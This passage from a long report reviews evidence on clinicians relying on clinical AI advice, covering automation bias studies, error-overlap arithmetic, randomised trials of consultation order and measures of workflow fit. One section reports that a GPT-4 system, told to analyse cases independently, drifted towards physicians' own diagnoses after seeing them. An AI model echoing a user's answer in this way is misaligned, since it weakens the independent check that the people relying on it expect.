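| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), which also reports that the most experienced group had more than 15 years of practice on average. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the cases in which the AI's advice was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, an error that can send a healthy woman for further tests.

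These numbers don't measure how much worse the radiologists did with wrong suggestions than they would have done alone. The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones, and the right suggestions may account for some of the 80% in the third column. The figure for very experienced radiologists also rests on only 60 readings (5 people and 12 mammograms).

A newer study used a real commercial tool and did measure unaided performance. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret 60 cases, first alone and then, six weeks later, with the tool. On the cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool. Eye tracking showed that their gaze settled on these images slightly less often and for slightly less time when they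 had the tool.

The readers improved on the tool's false alarms, though. Their specificity rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it, so they wrongly recalled fewer healthy women. Low suspicion scores beside the tool's marks may have reassured them. For example, one normal mammogram had marks with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%, and the number of readers who flagged it fell from six without the tool to two with it.

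This is a reason not to treat all of the AI's mistakes alike. A test with only false alarms might have suggested that this tool's errors were harmless or even useful. Testers need to include both missed findings and false alarms, and report the results for each separately.

### Would practising clinicians do better?

Students made up 97% of the participants in the nursing study, and most were undergraduates. The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, but the 12 licensed nurses gave only 120 ratings, or about 30 per display if the researchers divided them evenly. That isn't enough to show how licensed nurses as a group respond to a misleading prediction.

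Testing students may exaggerate the problem. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in brain scans. When the AI marked something that wasn't an aneurysm, the share of readings that were "unremarkable" dropped from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones.

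*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Five of the studies that found evidence of automation bias tested crowdworkers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. All four studies that found no automation bias tested experts on tasks like their own work.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, and then saw an AI's estimate. They abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in only 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. This rate also looks reassuring, but the rate when the AI was wrong must be higher, because the 560 include every assessment made with AI support. The experts switched from wrong to right only 29 times, so the AI's advice introduced more errors than it corrected.

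In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested 259 clinicians, nearly all of whom practised hospital medicine. The clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a mixture of these. The AI was a working model that made its own mistakes on real patients' records. For the conditions it tended to get wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI and 50% after seeing its inaccurate predictions.

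This, together with the results from Dratsch's radiologists and from the trained physicians who reasoned less well after flawed advice from a language model, is fairly good evidence that wrong advice harms practising clinicians' decisions as well as students'. The amount of harm varies a lot, and the nursing study's 96% to 120% is probably a poor estimate for an experienced intensive-care nurse.

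### An unfamiliar tool with too many errors

The researchers built the tools for the nursing study themselves, to represent applications already in use. Rayo's remark about the red bar suggests that the display strongly affected the result. A smaller bar, or a prediction that appeared only after the nurse had entered a rating, might have had less influence. Because the result may depend on the display, the study supports only limited conclusions about AI in general. But this is also a reason to use the method, since a hospital could run the same test to compare two displays.

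Participants also had only ten cases, spread over different conditions, to get used to the AI. A nurse who works with one tool for months could learn which of its predictions to doubt, or could see it be right so often that she stops looking for errors. Dratsch and colleagues used ten correct suggestions to build trust in their system, but a good tool on a real ward might give hundreds in a row.

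Critics most often object to the number of errors in these tests. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, and Sánchez points out that this is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. Adding up the results would therefore make the tool look much more harmful than it is. Reporting each band separately mostly avoids this, because a hospital can reweight the results by how often its own tool is wrong.

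The nursing study's figures show what reweighting does. If every prediction were either among the most correct or among the most misleading, and the gap without AI were the same for both, the average effect would be positive as long as misleading predictions made up less than

$$\frac{\text{gain}}{\text{gain}+\text{loss}}$$

of the total. With a gain of 53% and a loss of 120% that is 31%, and with a gain of 67% and a loss of 96% it is 41%. So a tool that seriously misled nurses about one patient in five would still improve their average performance. Supporters of the tool could fairly cite this as evidence that it helps, and Morey, Rayo and Woods could cite it as a reason to ignore the average.

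Reweighting can't correct for any effect the error rate has on how clinicians behave. A clinician who notices several bad suggestions in a row may become suspicious and do better on the next one. If clinicians are less watchful when errors are rare, a test with many errors would underestimate the harm each error does in practice. Checking this would require a test in which errors are as rare as they are in practice, which would need a great many cases.

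Working conditions could also change the results in either direction. Dratsch has suggested that making people feel accountable for their decisions can reduce automation bias. A nurse looking after a real patient is more accountable than a student rating an old case, but she is also busier. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants doing a non-clinical task were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra effort. In the pathology study, time pressure didn't make experts abandon correct judgements more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

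### Three rules, and the trouble with fixing faults

Morey, Rayo and Woods draw three rules from their work:

- Test the AI in collaboration with people, because nobody can work out from the algorithm's accuracy how its output will change their decisions. They add that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes.
- Use a range of challenging cases in which the AI excels, struggles and fails, and consider each of these separately.
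- Don't rely on patching, which means fixing each fault as a test finds it.

Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) lists only the first two as the published study's minimum requirements. The rule on patching comes from the AI Frontiers essay, which supports it more with argument than with the nursing data.

One reason to test clinicians on the AI's mistakes is that some faults will always remain after the known ones are fixed, because no test can cover everything that happens in a hospital. Another is that a patch can create a new fault.

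Jabbour and colleagues' experiment contains a good example of the second. Hiding harmful predictions is an obvious fix, so for one group of clinicians the researchers withheld every wrong prediction and displayed a message that the model was deferring to the clinician. Because they had the reference standard, they could identify wrong predictions far more reliably than any real system could. To make the setup more realistic, they also withheld some correct predictions, which made up about 11% of those withheld.

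Hiding the predictions recovered only part of the lost accuracy. It also made clinicians significantly more likely to leave out a treatment the patient needed than with no AI, especially if they had never used AI in their practice. Before seeing any of the AI's output, each had ticked a box to confirm that a withheld prediction could be positive or negative. Even so, some seem to have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. The researchers note that undertreating these patients may be more dangerous than overtreating them.

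Patching is still worthwhile. If a sepsis alert fails whenever a lab result arrives late, someone should fix it. But the hospital then has to test clinicians with the repaired tool, because the repair has changed what they see.

Morey, Rayo and Woods would put more effort into helping clinicians recognise and recover from errors that nobody predicted. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers fourteen design principles to support this kind of teamwork. The first item on the laboratory's preliminary list of such principles is that a machine should convey how its model of the world is wrong, even when it can't detect the error. A display can partly do this by showing which data the machine used. For example, if it shows that a sepsis score used a blood pressure from four hours ago, a nurse who has just taken a new reading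 can see the problem even though the software can't detect it.

The most practical objection is that joint activity testing is slow and expensive compared with running an algorithm on stored cases, and that it takes considerable expertise. The researchers admit this. Most of their laboratory's projects have had only 20 to 30 participants, and the laboratory recruited 462 for the nursing study by making enrolment part of a course activity. The team is now building software to prepare test cases faster and writing a guide to simpler analyses.

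The researchers defend the expense of this kind of testing by calling it the only reliable way at present to predict how people and AI will perform together in practice. Their essay doesn't support that claim with an example of a hospital where the test results matched what later happened to patients. They also developed the method they recommend, and Ohio State promotes it for commercial use. Still, their evidence shows that testing the AI and the clinicians separately can miss a serious problem, which is reason enough to test them together before using a tool on very sick patients.

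The nursing study also did not meet the researchers' own third rule. Each participant gave a rating and moved on, so nobody had a chance to recover from a misleading prediction. To test recovery, a study would have to continue the case with new vital signs that contradict the AI and measure how long nurses take to change their minds.

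## The case for judging AI as a fallible second opinion

Doctors ask colleagues for second opinions knowing that the colleague may be wrong. Adam Rodman, a physician at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and Laura Zwaan, who studies diagnostic error, would judge clinical AI on the same terms. In their 2026 editorial in BMJ Quality & Safety, they argue that a language model can improve care without being free of error or bias. They think studies should test whether the clinician and the model together do better than the clinician alone. On this view, the harm that Morey, Rayo and Woods found with misleading predictions doesn't by itself disqualify the tool, but has to be weighed against its benefits.

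*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* also recommends the same comparison over contests between AI and physicians, and it recommends measuring how long decisions take and how confident physicians feel.

### Can a biased tool help?

Rodman and Zwaan think that many tests of language models copy methods meant for something else. Sensitivity and specificity suit software that always gives the same output for the same input, but a language model's answer can change with the context or from one run to the next. Exam-style tests treat the model like a trainee who will take charge of patients, but Rodman and Zwaan see no compelling evidence that a model can manage patients independently.

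They are also sceptical of studies that find human-like biases in the models, because researchers often write the vignettes to induce a particular mistake. If a model makes that mistake, the study shows that it can happen, but not how often it happens in a clinic or whether a doctor would make the same mistake.

A model's bias might even help if the doctor leans the other way. In one of their examples, the model relies on how common a disease is in the whole population, while the doctor adjusts for local conditions. Suppose a patient's fever and rash raise the odds of measles tenfold. A model that starts from a national rate of 1 in 1,000 would put the probability of measles at about 1%. A doctor who knows that 1 in 20 recent patients at her clinic had measles would put it at about 34%. The difference gives her a reason to check which rate fits this patient.

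This only works if doctors treat a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Participants in the nursing study didn't reliably recognise misleading predictions, so it isn't safe to assume that they will. (Rodman and Zwaan also object to calling some effects of wrong advice automation bias, which is a dispute about what a study compares.)

### Four zones

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) offer a framework with two dimensions for deciding how clinician and AI should share the work. Relative accuracy is whether the clinician or the AI is right more often, and complementarity of errors is the degree to which they fail on different cases. Together they define four zones: human-dominant, AI-dominant, hybrid review and disagreement resolution. The examples that follow are illustrations, and the border between the last two zones is open to interpretation.

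Deciding whether a frail patient who lives alone can go home from the emergency department is probably human-dominant. The doctor saw the patient struggle to stand, and the records the AI reads don't mention it. If the AI is less accurate on such decisions and catches little that the doctor would miss, she can reasonably decide without the AI.

Clearing normal chest X-rays could be AI-dominant, provided the AI is more accurate than radiologists at this task and radiologists rarely catch its mistakes. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes a rival proposal that would divide much more of the work this way. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind it, says radiologists today are "afraid to trust AI fully, but too reliant to ignore it", and he wants radiologists and AI to have clear roles instead of sharing decisions.

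In hybrid review, the clinician and the AI both examine the case, and the clinician weighs the two readings. An essay in TIME by Murali Doraiswamy and the software executive Marc Benioff describes a tool that helped expert radiologists find subtle spots in MRI scans but often flagged harmless blurs as dangerous. The recommendation was for radiologists to read the scan carefully before consulting the tool.

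Toro-Tobon describes a thyroid nodule that the endocrinologist considers a benign cyst and the AI flags as suspicious. This is a case for disagreement resolution. If the endocrinologist and the AI are both usually right and make mistakes on different nodules, their disagreement is informative, and a second specialist or a biopsy could settle it.

The invented test of 200 cases shows how good that extra step has to be. Clinicians and tool disagreed on 54 cases, and the tool was right on 42 of them, or 78%. A specialist who reviewed all 54 would have to settle more than 78% correctly to beat the tool alone, but only more than 22% to beat the unaided clinicians. The clinicians who settled the disagreements themselves got 35 right, or 65%, which passes Rodman and Zwaan's test of beating unaided clinicians but fails Emanuel's test of beating the tool alone.

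### How to measure whether errors overlap

A second opinion can only help on cases where the first one was wrong and the second is right. To find out how many such cases there are, researchers need the clinician's unaided answer and the tool's answer on the same cases. They can then compare the number of shared misses with the number they would expect if the errors were independent, meaning that a clinician's error on a case made the tool no more or less likely to err on it:

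$$\text{expected shared misses}=n\times e_{C}\times e_{T}$$

Here *n* is the number of cases, and *e*<sub>C</sub> and *e*<sub>T</sub> are the error rates of the clinicians and the tool. In the 200-case test, this gives 200 × 25% × 10% = 5. The actual number was 8, so the errors overlapped more than we would expect if they were independent.

The overlap sets a ceiling on what the pair could achieve with perfect judgement about whom to believe:

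| Overlap of errors | Shared misses | Best possible accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| Independent errors | 5 | 97.5% |
| As observed | 8 | 96% |
| Complete (every tool error is also a clinician error) | 20 | 90% |

In the bottom row, the clinician and tool together can at best match the tool alone, and no training or redesign of the display could change that.

An excess of 3 shared misses is weak evidence, though. If the errors were independent, chance would typically move the count by about 2 in either direction. A test of 400 cases with the same proportions would have 16 shared misses where 10 were expected, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time.

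Clinicians and the tool can also miss the same cases because those cases are hard. Suppose 100 of the 200 cases are easy and 100 are hard. Clinicians miss 10 of the easy ones and 40 of the hard ones, while the tool misses 2 and 18. Even if errors are independent within each group, the expected number of shared misses is 0.2 + 7.2 = 7.4, which is almost the 8 observed. Evaluators should therefore do the calculation separately for each kind of case. An overlap that remains among cases of similar difficulty is more worrying, because it suggests something specific misleads both clinicians and the tool.

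Language models learn from text that people wrote, which is some reason to expect their errors to overlap with doctors' errors. A 2024 summary from NEJM reported that models such as GPT-4 show substantial human-like biases. Rodman and Zwaan reply that similar biases can have different causes, since a doctor's may come from emotion and a model's from statistical association. Neither point establishes how often doctors and models fail on the same patient.

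### A trial of two ways to consult the AI

Rodman also helped run a trial that comes close to the comparison he and Zwaan recommend. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues randomised 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, to two ways of working with a customised GPT-4. Physicians in the AI-first group saw its analysis before giving their own. Those in the AI-second group answered using their usual reference sources, pasted the case and their answers into the system, and then kept or revised those answers.

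The customised system also compared the two analyses, criticised each diagnosis and invited discussion. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases from Goh and colleagues' first trial. Two graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

| Who decided | Cases scored | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with usual sources (first answers of the AI-second group) | 146 | 75% |
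| Physicians with AI second | 146 | 82% |
| Physicians with AI first | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | 30 | 87% (90% in the paper's abstract) |

Both ways of using the AI therefore passed the test of beating the clinician alone, by 6.8 points with AI second (95% interval 4.0 to 9.6) and 9.9 points with AI first (4.7 to 15). Neither beat the AI alone. The difference between AI alone and physicians with AI wasn't significant, but the trial had only 30 AI answers, too few to show that they perform equally well.

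No separate group worked without AI throughout. Part of the AI-second group's 7-point gain could have come from taking a second look at the case rather than from the AI. Physicians may also have put less effort into first answers that they knew they could revise. That probably didn't matter much, because physicians without AI scored about the same on these cases in the earlier trial.

In the AI-second group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%). These are the parts of the answer that would affect a patient's care most directly. Eleven of the falls were by one point out of four and one was by two, while eight cases gained all four points. The ratio of rises to falls is much better than critics of AI might expect, but rubric points are a poor measure of harm, because losing one point could mean leaving out a useful blood test or abandoning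 the right diagnosis.

### When the second opinion has seen the first

The trial's most useful finding for designers came from an unplanned analysis. In the AI-second group, the prompt told the model to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but those answers apparently influenced its analysis anyway. The model's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the AI-second cases that the researchers sampled. When the model analysed the same cases without seeing anyone's answers, this happened in only 3%. The sample was small, at 29 cases from each group, but the difference is large.

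Agreement from a colleague who has already seen your answer is worth less than agreement from one who hasn't. A model that drifts towards the doctor's diagnosis also becomes less useful as a second opinion, because it is more likely to share the doctor's errors. An obvious remedy is to run the model on the case alone, save its answer, and only then show it what the doctor thinks. Testers should check for drift by running the model both with and without the doctor's diagnosis. If the model will see that diagnosis first in practice, testing it only without the diagnosis would underestimate how often the two make the same errors.

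It remains unclear whether the clinician or the AI should go first. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, but the interval ran from about 1 to 16, and this was one of several secondary results. The 52-study review by Liu and colleagues also favoured letting clinicians see the AI's output from the start. But seeing the AI's answer early could also anchor a clinician to a wrong one. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reported signs of overreliance in a randomised simulation where an AI made suggestions while physicians were still questioning the patient.

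### How large is the average gain?

Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and 7,274 case evaluations. Physicians with a language model diagnosed more accurately than physicians without one (*g* = 0.20, 95% interval 0.12 to 0.29). The gain was modest and varied substantially between studies. Wang and colleagues' caution about the evidence on such collaboration applies here too.

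Newer models may help more. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases before and after reading suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Average accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career physicians and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. Rare diseases are a favourable subject for AI because most doctors have seen few of them. This design, too, does not separate the effect of the AI from the effect of looking at a case a second time.

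Most of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed also reported benefits for human-AI teams, usually on short-term measures of a task. So the claim that a fallible tool can improve decisions has decent support, at least on paper cases. But beating the unaided clinician is an easy standard, as Vaccaro and colleagues' results showed. It is the right standard for a hospital that will keep its doctors in charge and is deciding whether to buy the tool, though it doesn't test whether doctors should be making the clinical decision at all.

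### What a hospital would have to know

To use the four zones, a hospital needs to know how accurate its clinicians are compared with its AI on each kind of case, and it rarely does. According to the TIME essay, few hospitals independently assess their AI tools, and many assume that clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration means a tool will work in their hospital.

Comparing the accuracy of clinicians and AI on each kind of case would take a lot of work. Suppose clinicians are right 85% of the time on one kind of case and the AI is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. A study would need roughly 700 such cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing ten kinds would take about 7,000 cases, each with a reference standard. A hospital could start with the few kinds where errors do the most harm and treat the AI as unproven on the rest.

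Accuracy isn't enough either, because the result also depends on how often clinicians follow the AI. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* simulated nurses who differed in experience and in how readily they deferred to the AI. When the nurses least inclined to defer were right on their own 70% of the time or less, no level of AI accuracy brought the team's predicted error rate below 10%. Axis Imaging News describes research in which AI tools affected individual radiologists' performance differently, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The same tool might therefore belong in different zones for different radiologists.

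The zones also move when a developer updates the model. A doctor can learn over years which colleague is good with rashes, but a language model may change several times in that period. Even a single version isn't consistent. Everett and colleagues found that their system could suggest different diagnoses to different physicians for the same written case. A hospital would need to repeat at least part of the test after each update and run each case more than once.

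### Harm to a few patients

An average gain can coexist with harm, as the 12 lowered scores in Everett and colleagues' trial show. Everett and colleagues say a safety assessment has to estimate how frequent and severe such losses are and how likely they are to hurt a patient. This partly agrees with Morey, Rayo and Woods, and the two approaches are easy to combine. Researchers could compare clinicians with and without the AI, as Rodman and Zwaan want, and separately report the cases where the AI gave wrong advice. Everett and colleagues didn't separate those cases, so their trial can't show how well physicians resisted the AI's mistakes.

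Rodman and Zwaan could fairly reply that colleagues also talk doctors out of correct diagnoses, and nobody bans second opinions because of it. But a popular model can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, while a colleague's mistaken belief affects only the patients of the few doctors who ask her. And if the next doctor to review the case consults the same model, that doctor's agreement provides little independent check.

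Doctors also choose when to ask a colleague, because asking takes time. Consulting an AI takes time too. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 added about two minutes per case in Goh and colleagues' second trial. Everett and colleagues had physicians consult the AI on every case, so their study could not show whether physicians would have asked for help on the cases they were getting wrong.

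## The case for testing AI inside real clinical work, and how to measure workflow fit

Unlike the physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial, a doctor on a busy ward may have only two minutes for a case, order treatment before the AI's advice appears, or never open the tool. Sivaraman and colleagues, human-computer interaction researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2025 that tests that omit these conditions often fail to show when AI helps clinicians and when it doesn't.

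In a position paper, researchers object to four popular measures: trust, reliance, acceptance, and performance on the AI's own task. They call these the "TRAP", after the initials, and say some of their own earlier studies fell into it. The measures suit a tool that does exactly the same job as the clinician, but clinical AI may instead fetch information, forecast several outcomes or help a team coordinate. The paper describes four pitfalls that result from testing every tool as if it did the clinician's job. It reports no new experiment, so the strength of its argument depends largely on the earlier studies it cites.

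### Accepting half the advice

Researchers often record only whether a clinician accepted or rejected a recommendation, but few treatment decisions are that simple. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) showed 24 intensive-care clinicians the records of four real patients with sepsis. For each patient, the clinicians decided whether to increase, reduce or leave unchanged the intravenous fluids and the vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure).

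The clinicians judged the first patient without AI. For the other three, they saw recommendations from a model trained on the records of 18,143 sepsis patients. The recommendation came first as plain text, then with a chart of the measurements behind it, and finally with a ranked list of alternatives. They thought aloud throughout.

With AI, they chose exactly what it recommended about 42% of the time. On the first patient, before seeing any recommendation, they had made the choice the AI would have recommended 33% of the time. Most of the agreement would therefore probably have happened anyway. The transcripts told the researchers more:

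| Pattern | Clinicians | How they used the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision as if the AI weren't there |
| Negotiate | 12 | Took some parts of a recommendation and changed, delayed or rejected others |
| Consider | 3 | Followed a recommendation completely or not at all, depending on how sure they were |
| Rely | 2 | Accepted at least part of every recommendation |

One of the negotiators didn't object to a small dose of vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and wait a couple of hours. A yes-or-no score would count that as a rejection.

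But negotiating isn't necessarily safe. Without AI, 63% of decisions matched what most senior doctors in the study chose, and with AI only 50% did, although the drop wasn't statistically significant. Of the 36 AI-assisted decisions that differed from the senior doctors' choice, only 6 fully matched the AI's. The AI may have led clinicians away from the usual treatment and towards a third option that neither the AI nor most senior doctors had chosen. Nobody knows which treatment was best for these patients, but combining parts of two sound plans can make a bad one, and measuring how often clinicians accept the AI's advice wouldn't detect this.

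This study is one of the main ones behind the call for realistic testing, but it was not very realistic. The researchers chose patients for whom the model disagreed with common practice, so the study can't show how often clinicians would negotiate on an ordinary day. The sessions also took place on Zoom, with old records.

### When the test gives the AI the wrong role

In a typical experiment, the clinician reads a case, sees the AI's answer and then decides. In a hospital, the same model might send alerts to the bedside or sort patients into a queue, and clinicians might respond to it differently.

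An accurate alert can be useless if it comes after the doctor has already acted. Suppose a sepsis tool sends 100 correct alerts, but in 55 cases the doctor has already ordered antibiotics. Those 55 alerts don't lower the tool's sensitivity, but at most 45 of the 100 could have led to earlier treatment.

Tests on stored records can hide this problem. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, point out that developers commonly let a model use a test result from the moment someone takes the sample. In practice the result is available only when the laboratory reports it, so the model seems able to warn doctors earlier than it could.

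The surroundings matter as well as the timing. The best-known example, now mainly of historical interest, is *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), a study of eye screening in Thailand. Nurses photographed the retinas of people with diabetes, and Google's software checked the images for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can lead to blindness. The lead researcher's own account, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), describes regular visits to 11 clinics over eight months.

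Lighting varied between clinics, and the software rejected some blurred or dark photographs as "ungradable". Under the study's original rules, every patient with an ungradable photograph had to see an eye specialist, so some could travel and miss a day's work unnecessarily. The team changed the rules so that specialists first reviewed these photographs alongside the patient's records. The system also let nurses identify a positive result on the spot and refer the patient sooner, a benefit that an accuracy test would not have measured.

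*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later study in Thailand's national screening programme, included 7,651 patients. The software was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease, and specialists checked every image as a precaution. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that between 8% and 39% of images in Thai screening failed the quality threshold, and that poor lighting and weak internet connections affected the service. Better software may reduce the number of failures, but it can't read images that are too dark to show the retina. A clinic manager can't tell from the accuracy figure whether 8 or 39 of every 100 photographs will need a person to look at them.

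### A wrong answer that prompts the right test

An AI tool usually handles one part of a clinician's task. For example, it may look for a single finding on an X-ray, while the radiologist has to write a report that helps another doctor treat the patient. Sivaraman and colleagues think that researchers who run experiments on misleading advice are too quick to treat a wrong diagnosis as the final outcome. The wrong diagnosis might lead the doctor to order a test or an early follow-up visit that turns out to help.

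The intensive-care study gives this some support. Eleven of the 24 clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside before going further, such as an ultrasound or the result of raising the patient's legs to see whether more fluid would help. One said that if the AI disagreed about fluids, they would walk into the room, do both checks and decide from the results. Even a wrong recommendation could improve the decision if it prompted these checks.

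However, clinicians only said they would do this, and the study gave them no way to do it. They might not do it on a night shift with ten other patients. Extra tests, such as a needless biopsy, can also do harm. A fair test would have to follow patients long enough to count the extra tests the AI prompted and record what each one found.

### Uses outside the decision

Clinicians also find uses for AI that its designers didn't plan, and researchers would miss these if they measured only clinicians' accuracy. Some clinicians use a tool's explanation to help a patient understand a risk, or to justify a decision to colleagues. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026), a study of a risk-prediction tool called AICare, quotes a kidney nurse who thought the tool could serve as "a small alarm bell" when she talked to patients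 at follow-up visits.

Such uses can make a tool worth having without making it safe. A patient shown a smooth, convincing curve may be slower to question a wrong forecast, and so may a colleague who hears the same explanation. Researchers who find an unexpected use still have to check what happens when the AI makes a mistake during that use.

### What a test of workflow fit would record

Workflow fit is how well the tool's timing, form and demands suit the work in which the decision is made. Choudhury (2022), in *Toward an Ecologically Valid Conceptual Framework for the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, recommends a framework called SEIPS, which examines how people, technology, tasks and surroundings affect one another. It is a useful reminder to look beyond the doctor and the screen. A practical test could record the following:

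| Measure | How to record it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of advice | Time stamps for the advice, the clinician's first note and the first order | Whether the advice came early enough to matter |
| Time to decision | Minutes from opening the case to placing the order | Whether the tool saves time or adds a step |
| Interruptions | An observer counts tasks that clinicians break off, and whether they return to them | Harm to work on other patients |
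| Checks of source data | Software logs of the images and results that clinicians open | Whether clinicians verify the advice |
| Overrides | The clinician's reason, and a later review of who was right | Whether a rejection was sensible |
| Workload | A questionnaire after a block of cases | How demanding the work felt |
| Work shifted to others | Extra reviews, phone calls, referrals and patient visits | Costs outside the room |

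Researchers can't easily find out what a clinician thought before seeing the AI's advice. Asking every clinician to write down a first opinion would show this, but it would also change the workflow and might make them more independent of the AI than usual. A first note or order is less complete evidence, but collecting it doesn't interrupt anyone's work.

Interruptions can take up a lot of time. The Epic Sepsis Model produced about 181 alerts per 1,000 hospital stays, 22 of them correct. If each alert took a nurse three minutes (an invented figure), the total would be about nine hours, or 25 minutes for every correct alert. A hospital may think this is well worth it, but it should know that the time comes from other patients.

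A count of overrides is hard to interpret because clinicians reject advice for very different reasons. In the intensive-care study, some objected to the doses. The model could recommend 75 mL of fluid over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". Eight expected the AI to follow the sepsis guidelines, but it sometimes recommended vasopressors where the guidelines recommend starting with fluids. Liability can also be a reason. Choudhury surveyed 265 US clinicians and found that some refused to use AI because they didn't want responsibility for its faults. The developer could fix the doses, but improving the software won't resolve concerns about liability.

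The usual way to measure workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire from the US space agency. People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how badly they think they performed. The simplest version, the raw score, is the average of the six ratings, each from 0 to 100:

$$\text{raw TLX}=\frac{\text{mental}+\text{physical}+\text{time}+\text{effort}+\text{frustration}+\text{performance}}{6}$$

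Suppose a nurse gives ratings of 60, 10, 50, 50, 30 and 40, in that order. Her score is 240 / 6 = 40. If a new tool cuts mental demand to 40 but raises frustration to 50, her score is still 40. The average doesn't show either change, so researchers should report the six ratings as well.

### An AI that listens to the consultation

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, published in September 2026, came closer to a real consultation than most diagnostic experiments. Thirteen family doctors from Madrid each spoke to 20 simulated patients, whose voices and answers came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The doctors had to decide what to ask and which examinations to request. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, a separate AI assistant listened and showed a changing list of possible diagnoses, with suggested questions and examinations.

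The doctors then gave up to three diagnoses. Three other doctors marked them without knowing who had used the AI.

| Outcome (accuracy and agreement adjusted for doctor and case) | Without AI | With AI | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis among up to three | 62.3% | 74.6% | +12.3 points (2.7 to 22.6) |
| Correct first diagnosis | 47.8% | 57.0% | +9.2 points (−1.0 to 20.1) |
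| First diagnosis agrees with the AI's wrong suggestion | 38.8% | 55.8% | +17.0 points (−2.7 to 36.8) |
| Average length of consultation | 5 min 29 s | 6 min 4 s | +35 s |

The AI helped doctors include the right diagnosis on their list, but it is less clear that it helped them put that diagnosis first. Both matter because a diagnosis in third place can still lead to the right test, while a busy doctor may act on the first.

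The third row is the study's indicator of over-reliance. When doctors could see the AI's suggestions, they agreed with the wrong ones 55.8% of the time. The AI also ran in the background during consultations where doctors couldn't see it, and their decisions still matched its wrong suggestions 38.8% of the time. Without that comparison, readers might have blamed the AI for all of the errors in the first group, though most would probably have happened anyway. The remaining 17 points may be harm from the AI or chance, because its main suggestion was wrong in only 98 consultations.

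An exploratory analysis found that the AI raised accuracy by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 on the easiest. Both effects are probably exaggerated, which weakens the argument for using AI only on hard cases. The researchers called a case hard if the doctors without AI did badly on it in this same study. Some of those doctors were unlucky, so the doctors with AI would have looked better on those cases even if the AI had no effect. Similarly, some of the doctors without AI were lucky on the easy cases, which makes the AI look worse there.

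The doctors without AI also couldn't look anything up or ask a colleague, which they could do in a clinic, so the study probably overstates how much the AI would add to normal practice. The conversations were fairly lifelike, but the doctors took part from home, wearing headsets, and were told to find a quiet place where nobody would interrupt them. The extra 35 seconds per patient might not matter there, but over 30 patients a day it would add up to more than 17 minutes. Medsys AI, which makes the tool, is listed among the authors' affiliations, though the researchers published their data and code so that others can check the analysis.

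### More confidence without a clear gain in accuracy

The AICare study measured more aspects of the work. Zhu and colleagues tested 16 clinicians, including nurses and medical students, at three Chinese hospital sites. Kidney specialists and their colleagues estimated whether dialysis patients would die within a year, and obstetricians estimated the risk of premature birth. Each clinician judged ten past cases, five with AICare and five with an ordinary summary of the same records. Some used AICare first and others second.

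AICare draws a curve of the patient's risk across visits, lists the measurements that most affect it, and adds a summary written by a language model. Clinicians can select a measurement to see how it has changed.

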